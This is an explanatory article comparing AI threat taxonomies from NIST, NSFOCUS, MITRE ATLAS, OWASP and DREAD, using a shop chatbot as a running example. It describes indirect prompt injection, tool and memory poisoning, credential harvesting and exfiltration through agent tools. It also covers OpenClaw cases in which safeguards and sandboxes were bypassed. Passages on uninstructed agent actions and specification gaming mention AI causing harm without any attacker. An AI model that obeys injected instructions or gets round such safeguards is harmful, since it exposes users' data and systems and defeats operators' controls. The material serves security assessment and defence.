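# How AI threat matrices classify content, model, multimodal, agent and system-damage risks

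## What does an AI threat matrix classify?

An AI threat taxonomy sorts attacks on AI systems, and sometimes failures with no attacker, into named categories. A threat matrix is a taxonomy laid out as a grid, for example with attackers' goals across the top and their methods beneath. Companies use these taxonomies to plan security tests and to describe incidents in terms that other companies can compare.

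The schemes began with two main concerns. Content risk is the risk that a model produces harmful, false or forbidden output. Model risk is the risk that someone poisons, deceives or copies the model itself, or makes it reveal its training data. Newer entries deal with system damage, which is harm done through an AI system to files, services, accounts or machines outside the model. One attack can involve all three. For example, a poisoned model may write faulty code, which may then delete a customer's files.

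### The basic terms

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends replies. A threat is a person or event that could do harm, such as a fraudster who wants other customers' details. A vulnerability is a weakness that the fraudster can exploit. In this case, the chatbot cannot reliably distinguish the shop's instructions from the text of an email. The fraudster carries out an attack when he sends an email containing an instruction to forward recent emails to his own address. The impact is the resulting harm, here the disclosure of private emails.

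Risk combines likelihood and harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a measure of how far a possible event threatens an organisation or system and how severe the outcome would be. The shop's risk is small if the chatbot sees one letter at a time and a clerk approves each reply. It is much larger if the chatbot can search the whole inbox and send mail unsupervised, although the vulnerability is the same.

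An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or take something from it. The shop's inbox and the company that supplied the model are two such points.

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions, often over many steps. It can call functions known as tools to do things such as send mail, run code or change a database. Ordinary software sends the model a prompt, reads the output, runs any tool the output calls for and puts the result into the next prompt. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources.

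Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. An application combines the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, with the user's message and perhaps some documents. Prompt injection works because the model receives all of this as a single run of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data.

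The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instruction. It is indirect when the instruction arrives in something the model reads, such as a web page or the fraudster's mail, and the user is then often the victim. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around restrictions on a model's output, for example by having it play a character who never refuses. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as overlapping. They differ in the shop's case, where the fraudster can succeed without asking for any forbidden content because forwarding a letter may be something the chatbot does every day.

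### Four forms of classification

A grid of attacker goals and methods follows an attack through its stages. The best-known example for AI is MITRE ATLAS, which calls the goals tactics and the methods techniques. Analysts use such a grid to reconstruct what an attacker did and in what order, or to rehearse an attack. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) value ATLAS because it ties its entries to documented cases, which makes risk assessments more realistic.

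A ranked list instead helps developers decide what to fix first when they have little time before launch. One example is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a software-security organisation. Kiribuchi and colleagues find it clear and practical, but note that it gives little information about what an attacker must be able to do or how the attack methods work.

Other schemes start from the attacker's goal. The main example is NIST's, which suits someone who knows what needs protecting, such as the confidentiality of customers' letters, and wants to see every method that could compromise it.

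The remaining form is a grid of system layers or life-cycle stages. The layers might be the data, the model, the surrounding application and the underlying hardware, and the stages might run from data collection through training to daily use. This format helps because different teams usually look after different layers or stages, and each can find its own part. Kiribuchi and colleagues cite a survey by Hu and colleagues that maps threats onto data collection, preprocessing, training and inference (the stage at which a trained model answers requests). They also found a drawback in Japan's AI Quality Management Guideline, where the explanation of a single attack is scattered over several sections.

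The fraudster's mail fits into all four types of taxonomy. A grid of goals and methods would show it as a series of steps, from getting the text in front of the model to getting the letters out. A ranked list would put it under one heading, prompt injection. A scheme based on objectives would put it under privacy, and a life-cycle grid would put it under daily use. Because taxonomies classify attacks on different bases, two of them can put the same attack in different places without either being wrong.

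### How NIST sorts attacks by objective

NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2) first separates predictive AI from generative AI. Predictive systems assign labels or estimate values, as a spam filter does. Generative systems produce text, images or other content. Within each group, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the system property the attacker seeks to violate. They list three attacker objectives for predictive AI (availability, integrity and privacy) and add a fourth, misuse, for generative AI. The table applies these objectives to a spam filter and to the shop's chatbot.

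| Attacker's objective | Against a spam filter | Against the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: disrupt other people's use of the system | Corrupt training data makes the filter too inaccurate to use | A mail tells the chatbot to finish a long task before it answers anyone |
| Integrity: make the system perform wrongly, in the attacker's favour | Altered wording gets spam past the filter | A mail causes the chatbot to summarise a complaint falsely |
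| Privacy: obtain restricted information | Repeated queries show whether a certain letter was in the training data | A mail causes the chatbot to forward correspondence |
| Misuse: get round the owner's restrictions | No such category | A user jailbreaks the chatbot and obtains forbidden text |

Evasion and poisoning are methods of attack, not the top level of the taxonomy, although the chapter on predictive AI has separate parts for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In an evasion attack, someone violates a finished model's integrity by altering its input so that it gives the wrong answer. Researchers have used evasion to make image classifiers read stop signs as speed-limit signs. In a poisoning attack, someone interferes with training by planting examples in the data or changing the model directly. The purpose may be to violate integrity or to ruin the system for everyone. Vassilev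 and colleagues describe an attempted poisoning attack with an integrity objective, in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to make Gmail's spam filter let other malicious mail through undetected.

Privacy has an unusually broad meaning here. It covers membership inference, which establishes whether a particular record was in the training data, and the reconstruction of the records themselves. It also covers model extraction, which uses queries to steal a model's parameters or design. In traditional cybersecurity, that theft would be a confidentiality violation, a difference in usage that Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge.

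NIST uses "misuse" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean deliberately circumventing technical restrictions that the system's owner has imposed. The category does not cover a swindler who asks a chatbot for a polite business letter and uses it dishonestly, because he has not circumvented any restriction.

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker knows and controls. For generative AI, the attacker may control training data, the model's parameters or the resources that the model reads, or he may only be able to send queries. Direct prompt injection requires query access, while indirect prompt injection requires control of a resource that the model reads. The fraudster has that control once the shop's system accepts his mail.

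Sorting by objective produces repetition, because one method can serve several aims. In the index for generative AI, prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Model poisoning has three reference numbers across the whole index. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use. They instead sort attacks into eleven types by technical method, then link each type to its impacts. Vassilev and colleagues repeat the entries on purpose, and the repetition does little harm to a reader who starts from the property at stake, but the number of entries is not the number of distinct attacks. The index also has a fifth heading, supply chain attacks, which describes a route into the system, while the other headings describe aims.

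NIST published the first version of these guidelines, by Vassilev and colleagues, in January 2024 and the final one in March 2025. The 2025 edition was still current in mid-November 2026, when NIST's publication page listed no successor. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the 2025 edition renamed the "abuse" category "misuse" to cover a wider range of exploits, and added a section on the security of agents.

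In a two-paragraph section on agents, Vassilev and colleagues explain that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them, including both kinds of prompt injection. Tools increase the possible harm, because an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run arbitrary code or take data out of the agent's environment. They describe security research on agents as "still in its early stages". The taxonomy has no separate attacker objective for agents. It puts hijacking under integrity and a leak from a connected mailbox under privacy, in an entry called "compromising connected resources". If a hijacked agent deletes a database, the closest category is integrity, which covers the AI system's misbehaviour but not the loss of the database. Neither index has an entry for images or sound, because the taxonomy does not sort attacks by the type of data that carries them.

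### Target, instrument and source

NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks that target AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues exclude conventional attacks on the computers that host a model and failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Any wider classification also needs to consider attackers who use AI as an instrument against someone else, and AI systems that cause harm when nobody has attacked anything. For example, the shop's chatbot is the target of the fraudster's mail. AI is his instrument if he has a language model write convincing letters to deceive the shop's staff. The chatbot is the source of harm if it deletes a folder of unanswered complaints because the manager told it to clear the backlog.

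Li and Fung make similar distinctions in their survey, with separate categories for prompt injection, attacks on training or input data, misuse by criminals, and risks intrinsic to agents, such as pursuing a goal that differs from the user's. Criminals can use a model as an instrument without attacking it. In one study they cite, several chatbots of the time, including GPT-4 and versions of Claude, produced working phishing emails and imitations of well-known brands' websites, often without an elaborate jailbreak. If a criminal has to jailbreak the model first, it is both a target and an instrument.

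US government guidance covers all three situations, but in separate documents. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* reports that the December 2025 draft has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems (AI as target), "Thwart" covers attacks that rely on AI (AI as instrument), and "Defend" covers defenders' own use of AI. None is devoted to harm without an attacker, but NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, published a month later, includes it. Besides hostile data and insecure models, the request mentions agents that harm security without adversarial input, for instance through specification gaming, where a system satisfies its objective as written but in a way its designers did not want.

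NIST's plans for its general guidance on incident response divide the field differently. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would thus group some cases of AI as an instrument with cases of AI as a source. It is being considered because a technically secure system can still do damage through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions.

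The most precise definition of AI as a source of threats comes from voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. SI stands for super intelligence, which federal agencies must now write instead of artificial intelligence in most documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that obeys an injected prompt therefore counts as instructed, and the primary cause is the prompt injection rather than the agent's own conduct.

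Under this rule, the same damage can belong in different classes. If the shop's complaints folder disappears, the class depends on whether a letter in the inbox told the chatbot to delete it. To find out, an investigator needs a record of what the chatbot read. The classes can also overlap. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to, the break-in is a control incident for the agent's operator and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for the other company.

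## What is in a risk-threat matrix for language models?

The AI LLM Risk Threat Matrix classifies threats by the part of the system they affect. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS (2026) first proposed it in 2024 with five areas: foundational, data, model, application and identity security. For the shop's chatbot, data security would cover the customers' emails, and model security the language model itself. Application security would cover the software that reads and sends mail, and identity security the accounts and permissions. Foundational security usually covers the underlying machines and networks. The matrix also covers three stages of the life cycle, which NSFOCUS calls training, deployment and application. As a stage, "application" means everyday use, although it is also the name of one of the five areas.

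NSFOCUS revised the matrix in January 2026 in response to what it called a shift in AI security over three years. By its account, the main concern in 2024 was content, meaning the dialogue with the model and output that broke the rules. In 2025 the concern moved to protocols, because the spread of MCP tools exposed business systems as well as chat windows, and companies had to decide which links in a chain of tool calls they could trust. For 2026 NSFOCUS expected a move to "intent sovereignty", its term for stopping attackers from manipulating what an agent perceives and, through that, what it tries to do. The company cites no incidents to support this chronology.

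### The 14 added risks

The revision added 14 risks. The table gives them under NSFOCUS's names and categories, with a last column that sorts them by subject.

| Category | Added risk | What happens | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and privilege | Unauthorized Access to System Resources via MCP | Someone uses MCP tools to reach sensitive resources without permission | MCP |
| Identity and privilege | Privilege Escalation in Action Module | Poor control of permissions lets an agent exceed its authority | Other agent risk |
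| Identity and privilege | Multi-Agent Identity Spoofing | An attacker forges an agent's identity to get past authentication | Other agent risk |
| Application and behaviour | MCP Tool Poisoning Attack | An attacker puts malicious prompts in a tool's description | MCP |
| Application and behaviour | MCP Hidden Instruction Attack | An attacker conceals instructions in a tool's description with special tags or encoding | MCP |
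| Application and behaviour | MCP Carpet-bombing Scam | An attacker changes a tool's description after the client has authorised the tool | MCP |
| Application and behaviour | MCP Instruction Override Attack | Malicious instructions displace a tool's proper function and leave a lasting backdoor | MCP |
| Application and behaviour | Environment Injection Attack | Instructions planted in an agent's surroundings lead it to perform unauthorised operations | Other agent risk |
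| Application and behaviour | Unexpected Code Execution | An agent runs code that nobody expected, which leads to intrusion or altered data | Other agent risk |
| Application and behaviour | Multi-modal Collaborative Injection Attack | An attacker uses the links between several kinds of data to embed instructions | Multimodal |
| Model algorithms | Multi-modal Content Compliance Risk | A model produces forbidden content across several kinds of data and so evades detection | Multimodal |
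| Model algorithms | Intent Disruption & Goal Manipulation | Particular inputs divert an agent from its original goal | Other agent risk |
| Model algorithms | Cross-modal Hallucination | A model produces false content, or its text and images contradict each other | Multimodal |
| Data | Cascading Hallucination Attack | False information spreads between agents through shared memory | Other agent risk |

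NSFOCUS added three risks under identity and privilege, seven under application and behaviour, three under model algorithms, one under data and none under foundational security. Ten of these 14 risks concern permissions or the software around the model, so a company could not deal with them just by buying a better-trained model.

Five of the additions concern MCP, three concern multimodal systems and six concern other agent risks. Thus 11 of the 14 deal with agents or the tools they use, which shows that these technologies prompted most of the revision. Agent risks appear in all four categories, so a team responsible for agents would have to read the whole list. The additions only loosely fit the company's chronology, which makes MCP the theme of 2025, because five of the risks added in 2026 concern MCP and only one entry mentions the agent's intent.

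Neither count measures how common or serious the attacks are, and some entries are much broader than others. Tool poisoning, hidden instructions and the "carpet-bombing scam" all rely on malicious text in a tool's description and differ mainly in how and when the attacker puts it there. If NSFOCUS had treated them as one risk, MCP would have three entries, the same as multimodal systems. Environment injection, by contrast, is a single entry that could cover a web page, a file or the fraudster's email to the shop.

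Some of the English names are also misleading. The five MCP entries deal with tools, tool descriptions and client authorisation, which suggests that MCP has its usual meaning, Model Context Protocol. NSFOCUS instead expands it as "Multi-Agent Communication Protocols", which would lead readers to expect entries about messages between agents. "Carpet-bombing scam" is probably a mistranslation of "rug pull", the common English name for a tool that becomes malicious after the user has approved it.

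### Where system damage appears

The 14 additions have no separate category for system damage, which appears only as a consequence of other risks. The clearest case is unexpected code execution, which NSFOCUS describes as leading to system intrusion or data tampering. Unauthorised access through MCP, privilege escalation and environment injection could also cause damage, but their descriptions mention only the access or the forbidden operation.

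If an email makes a shop's chatbot delete a folder of complaints, the case belongs under environment injection in the matrix. If the chatbot should never have had permission to delete folders, it also belongs under privilege escalation. No entry covers the loss of the folder itself. This helps an engineer decide which weakness to repair, but it is less useful to a manager who wants to know how many of the listed risks could destroy the shop's records.

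The list also mixes attacks with failures that can happen without an attacker. An agent may exceed its authority because someone set its permissions badly, and a multimodal model may contradict itself without any hostile input. NSFOCUS calls the spread of false information through shared memory an "attack", although an ordinary error by one agent could spread the same way.

### A matrix from a product launch

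NSFOCUS unveiled the revised matrix at a product launch on 22 January 2026 and described it a week later in a post listed on its website under both "Blog" and "Press Releases". At the launch, it also introduced three products for agent security. One inventories a company's agents, tools and MCP connections, another monitors agents' intent and behaviour as they run, and the third tests agents with simulated attacks. The company already sold related products. Its *Building a Full-Lifecycle Defense System for Large Language Model Security*, from October 2025, advertises a scanner with more than 100,000 test cases that simulates 21 types of attack.

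A company that sells protection against agent attacks has an incentive to list many of them. That is a reason not to treat the number of additions, or the emphasis on intent, as independent evidence of where the danger is. The entries may still be correct, and several describe well-known methods.

Independent discussion of the matrix appears scarce. Zhang, Lyu and Li (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, report using "NSFOCUS Risk Matrix v1" to develop an algorithm that sets thresholds and assigns risks to four levels, T1 to T4. Their paper came out before the 2026 revision, so it does not cover the 14 additions. It is also weak support for the earlier version because it contains basic errors. For example, it expands BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias in generated text, as "Barcode of Life Data Systems", a database for identifying species by their DNA.

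### Scoring by likelihood and impact

NSFOCUS's descriptions of the 14 additions include no scores or ranking, so a company using its matrix has to work out which risk to deal with first, a step that other matrices include. NSFOCUS nonetheless says that the matrix lets companies identify their risk priorities accurately.

*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) presents a matrix built around ten risks from an OWASP list. Each row gives a risk's causes, consequences and possible controls, and has spaces for its likelihood, impact and overall rating. It also identifies which of three groups the risk concerns: developers who fine-tune a model (train an existing model further for a particular task), developers who build applications on another company's model, and end users. Model theft, for example, concerns only the developers who fine-tune models, while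 prompt injection concerns all three groups.

The scoring follows OWASP's general method for software, which starts from the formula:

Risk = likelihood × impact

The formula gives a low risk rating to a likely attack that does almost no harm and to a ruinous attack that is almost impossible. Assessors score eight factors for likelihood and eight for impact, each from 0 to 9, and average each set. Pankajakshan and colleagues leave the scores blank in the general matrix and fill them in for an imaginary university chatbot that answers questions about courses and administration. They compare prompt injection with training data poisoning.

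| | Prompt injection | Training data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill, motive, opportunity, group size | 6, 4, 7, 6 | 6, 4, 0, 9 |
| Ease of discovery, ease of exploit, awareness, difficulty of detection | 9, 5, 9, 8 | 3, 3, 1, 8 |
| **Likelihood (average)** | **6.75, high** | **4.25, medium** |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability | 5, 0, 0, 7 | 0, 7, 0, 9 |
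| Financial damage, reputation, non-compliance, privacy | 7, 5, 5, 7 | 7, 9, 5, 7 |
| **Impact (average)** | **4.5, medium** | **5.5, medium** |
| **Risk rating** | **High** | **Medium** |

For prompt injection, the eight likelihood factors add up to 54, an average of 6.75. The impact factors add up to 36, an average of 4.5. The assessors convert each average into a level instead of multiplying the two as the formula implies. They then look up the pair of levels in a chart, where high likelihood and medium impact make a high risk. Poisoning would do more harm if it succeeded, but both impacts count as medium, so the levels do not show the difference.

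A small change near a boundary can have the opposite effect. In OWASP's standard chart, a likelihood of 6 or more is high. Suppose the university began reviewing its logs, lowering the detection score from 8 to 3, and made the attack difficult rather than easy to carry out, lowering the ease-of-exploit score from 5 to 3. The likelihood would fall to 47 ÷ 8 = 5.875, and its rating would drop from high to medium. The impact would stay the same, because Pankajakshan and colleagues always assume the attack has succeeded when they estimate it.

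The scores also depend on how an assessor interprets the facts. Pankajakshan and colleagues describe the loss of confidentiality from prompt injection as minimal and confined to non-sensitive data in their written analysis, but as extensive disclosure of critical data in their scoring table.

### Scoring with DREAD

DREAD is an alternative to the two-part formula that averages five criteria: damage, reproducibility (how easily someone can repeat the attack), exploitability (how little effort the attack takes), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker can find the weakness). In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) applied it to 50 attacks on language models in schools and universities, scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.5.

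They gave a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a system and demand payment, 10 for damage, 5 for reproducibility, 5 for exploitability, 10 for affected users and 5 for discoverability:

(10 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 5) ÷ 5 = 7

On their scale, 7 is a high risk. Zahid and colleagues add that criminals can now rent ransomware, which makes the attack easier to repeat. They say that a reproducibility score of 10 would raise the average to 9.5 and make the risk critical, but the average would be 40 ÷ 5 = 8, which is still high. The risk would be critical if exploitability also rose to 10, which is plausible because a criminal who rents ransomware needs less skill. The average would then be 9, the same as for the four attacks they rate as critical.

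Those four attacks are adversarial prompts, direct injection, multi-step jailbreaks and token smuggling, in which a user splits or encodes banned words to get them past a filter. Token smuggling scores 7.5 for both damage and affected users, less than ransomware on each, but 10 for the other three criteria. Such attacks score highly under DREAD because three of its five criteria concern ease and only two concern harm. Zahid and colleagues regard the criteria as independent, but their scoring rules weaken that claim, since an attack that requires no inside knowledge of the model can score 10 for both reproducibility and discoverability for that reason alone.

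Besides the four critical attacks, Zahid and colleagues rate 32 as high, 14 as medium and none as low, so the results do little to narrow down a school's priorities. They acknowledge that the scores are subjective and that other experts would probably choose different ones.

Such differences can be large even between the two studies of education. Pankajakshan and colleagues consider poisoning training data difficult and give it 3 out of 9 for ease of exploitation. Zahid and colleagues give dataset poisoning 10 out of 10 for exploitability and rate it a high risk overall. They disagree partly because Pankajakshan and colleagues were scoring one university whose staff check its data sources by hand, while Zahid and colleagues were scoring typical uses across the sector.

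## How does MITRE ATLAS classify attacks on AI agents?

MITRE ATLAS, the grid of attackers' goals (tactics) and methods (techniques), lists attacks on agents throughout the matrix rather than in a separate section. For example, if an attacker makes an agent look up a password, that goes under Credential Access, along with other password theft. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, labels each technique according to the evidence behind it, whereas the two education studies used experts' scores.

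### The parts of the matrix

Some techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection, for example, has direct, indirect and triggered forms. In the triggered form, the instruction takes effect only after a certain event. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are measures against particular techniques, and case studies, which describe an attack as a sequence of techniques.

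MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older matrix of attacks on ordinary computer networks. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, the matrix had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The current data file, version 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026), also has 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways of reaching a model, from using a public product to knowing the model's internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

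According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release of ATT&CK split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS 2026.07 still has the single tactic, so a company that uses both matrices has to decide for itself which of the two new ATT&CK tactics an AI technique belongs to.

### One attack from first access to impact

If the shop's chatbot also kept a memory between conversations and could search and delete mail, the fraudster could do much more than obtain a few recent emails. The table shows the steps of such an attack, with tactics and techniques paired as in MITRE's (2026) investigation of the agent software OpenClaw.

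| Tactic | Technique | What happens at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application | The fraudster sends an email with hidden instructions to the shop's public address |
| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | The chatbot reads the email and the model follows the instructions |
| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | The chatbot saves a note telling it to copy future letters to an outside address |
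| Credential Access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | The chatbot searches the inbox for passwords that staff have sent one another |
| Collection | Data from AI Services | The chatbot gathers customers' letters |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The chatbot sends the letters out in what looks like an ordinary reply |
| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The chatbot deletes the originals |

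An attack does not have to use every tactic. A fraudster who wanted only the letters could skip persistence, credentials and destruction. The rows help a defender because different measures work at different steps. If a clerk had to approve outgoing mail, the letters might never leave the shop, but the chatbot would still have followed the fraudster's instructions and might still delete the originals.

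Some steps fit their tactics poorly. MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code, but the fraudster's email contains only ordinary sentences. It defines Defense Evasion as avoiding AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors, but the OpenClaw investigation lists attacks that switch off an agent's own safeguards under it. MITRE last changed both definitions in April 2025, before it added most of its agent techniques, so analysts have to apply the tactics more loosely than their definitions allow.

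### The main agent techniques

In MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an attacker manipulates the context, which is the text a model receives before it answers, to change how the agent behaves from then on. In the memory version, the attacker gets the model to save an instruction or preference, which the agent then loads in later conversations. In the thread version, the instruction sits among the earlier messages of one conversation and works for as long as the software keeps feeding those messages back to the model, so starting a new conversation would remove it.

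MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers attacks on an agent's tools, including those it reaches through MCP. The attacker changes the description or parameters of a harmless tool that the agent already uses, adds hidden logic to it or redirects its output, and the agent keeps calling it as usual. Wiping the agent's memory would not help, because the malicious part is in the tool. *SoK* (2026), a paper on classifying prompt injection, lists tool poisoning as one ATLAS technique with three sub-techniques, whereas NSFOCUS has several entries for malicious tool descriptions.

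ATLAS distinguishes two ways of stealing passwords and access keys through an agent. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, the attacker uses the agent's tools to search places where people leave them, including shared drives, code repositories, Slack messages and private notes. In Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, the attacker takes the keys that the agent itself uses to connect to other services. The shop could limit the first attack by narrowing what the chatbot may search, but it would have to protect the configuration file to guard against the second.

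To get data out through an agent, an attacker needs a tool that can send data or save it somewhere. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes how an attacker can encode the data in the tool's inputs, such as the text of an email, a new document or a generated image. The attacker may inject a prompt that makes the agent call a legitimate tool, or may supply a malicious tool. A poisoned tool can also change the inputs or destination of a legitimate one, so that data leaks when the user makes an ordinary request. If the agent's job includes sending email, any of these attacks would be hard to notice in the logs because the emails would look like normal activity.

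ATLAS also has an entry for "AI agent clickbait", which covers lures for agents that operate a computer or web browser. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, argues that browsers operated by agents are vulnerable because an agent may obey a malicious instruction that seems to fit its task. ATLAS also lists agentic resource consumption as a sub-technique.

*SoK* points out that most agent entries in ATLAS describe the channel through which an attack arrives, the stage at which it happens or the attacker's goal. Only three named techniques and a list of strategies under LLM Jailbreak describe how the attacker constructs the malicious prompt. A tester could therefore try every agent technique in ATLAS once using only one style of wording, and a filter that catches that style might miss others.

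### What the maturity labels mean

In September 2025, MITRE began to label each technique by the strength of the evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
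- *Realized* means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The maturity labels help a company decide which attacks to prepare for first, and MITRE has since added a filter for them to the matrix. They do not measure harm or frequency, and a single incident is enough to make a technique "realized". In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. This is a reasonable first guess, but it probably understates the likelihood of new techniques, because victims may not notice or report an attack, and criminals may be only weeks away from using a method that researchers have shown to work on widely used software.

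A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different labels. For example, searching open technical databases for information about a victim's AI is "demonstrated", but two of its three sub-techniques, searching journals and searching technical blogs, are only "feasible".

### How ATLAS has grown

MITRE added the first agent techniques to ATLAS in version 5.0.0, which it dates to September 2025. Zenity, which worked on them with MITRE, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE's list for the release has 15 new entries, made up of seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Zenity may have left out one that applies to language models more generally. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in that release. Zenity has the same commercial interest as NSFOCUS, but MITRE decides which techniques to include in ATLAS and publishes a maturity label with each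 one.

Published counts for ATLAS often disagree, usually because they refer to different versions. The table gives only figures tied to a named version. The figures for 2.0.0 and 5.0.0 come from MITRE. Those for 5.1.0 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which takes them from MITRE's changelog, and those for 2026.05 come from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's data.

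| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – |

MITRE added a net 36 techniques in the 51 months between the first two versions in the table, and another 35 in the next eight months. The number of tactics is again the same as in the first of these versions, although the dates in the current file suggest that MITRE dropped the tactics it had imported in 2021 and wrote its own versions from 2022 onwards. Lateral Movement, the last to return, has a creation date of 27 October 2025.

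LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists the November 2025 figures under version 5.4.0. This is probably a mistake, because Vectra AI describes 5.4.0 as a February 2026 update that added to the matrix. In August 2026, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* listed 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies without naming a version. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since version 2026.05 had 101 techniques without them. The modification date in the data file can't be used to tell these versions apart, because it is 27 May 2026 for both 2026.05 and 2026.07.

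Part of the growth in 2026 came from a MITRE project called Secure AI, whose members include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Those totals cover a phase of work that ended with the April 2026 updates, not 2026 alone. MITRE also moved to monthly releases, so figures cited without a version number will go out of date even faster.

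ATLAS remains much smaller than ATT&CK, whose section on company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that works across a user's systems without continuous supervision. Users can extend it with downloadable packages called skills. On 9 February 2026, MITRE published a rapid investigation of four OpenClaw cases that had come to light in the previous two weeks.

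In the first case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. He could read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for connected applications. He also got the agent to use its skills by typing requests into the chat window, and gained full control of the container, the isolated environment where the software was running.

The second was a demonstration by researchers who uploaded a poisoned skill to ClawdHub, a site where developers share skills. A malicious prompt hidden in the skill allowed any code to run on the user's machine. They also exploited weaknesses in programming interfaces to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

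The third attack needed only one click on a link. The malicious page sent a forged request to the OpenClaw gateway on the user's computer and changed the agent's configuration. An attacker could then turn off the user confirmation prompts, break out of the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the agent) and run commands directly on the computer. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2026-25253.

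In the fourth case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input, so the model treated it as if it came from the system and called a tool that could run commands without restriction. The resulting script planted instructions in future system prompts. From then on, an attacker could send the agent new instructions from a remote server.

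The cases only partly support MITRE's conclusion that systems like OpenClaw create "entirely new exploit execution paths" that traditional security models do not cover. An exposed control panel is an old kind of mistake, and the third case relied on cross-site request forgery, a familiar attack on websites. The new element is how much an attacker gains once inside, because the agent already holds the credentials and tools the attacker needs. MITRE similarly says that the most dangerous exploits may be abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy, not just low-level bugs.

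Three steps recurred across the attacks: prompt injection (direct or indirect), calls to the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such steps "chokepoints", techniques that attackers rely on and that defenders should therefore deal with first. The advice is sensible, but the pattern comes from four cases involving one product, all by researchers. It is also hard to follow for configuration changes, because in February MITRE listed the mitigation for them as "still under investigation". For prompt injection, MITRE recommended filtering the model's input and output, and limiting which tools an agent may call after reading untrusted material.

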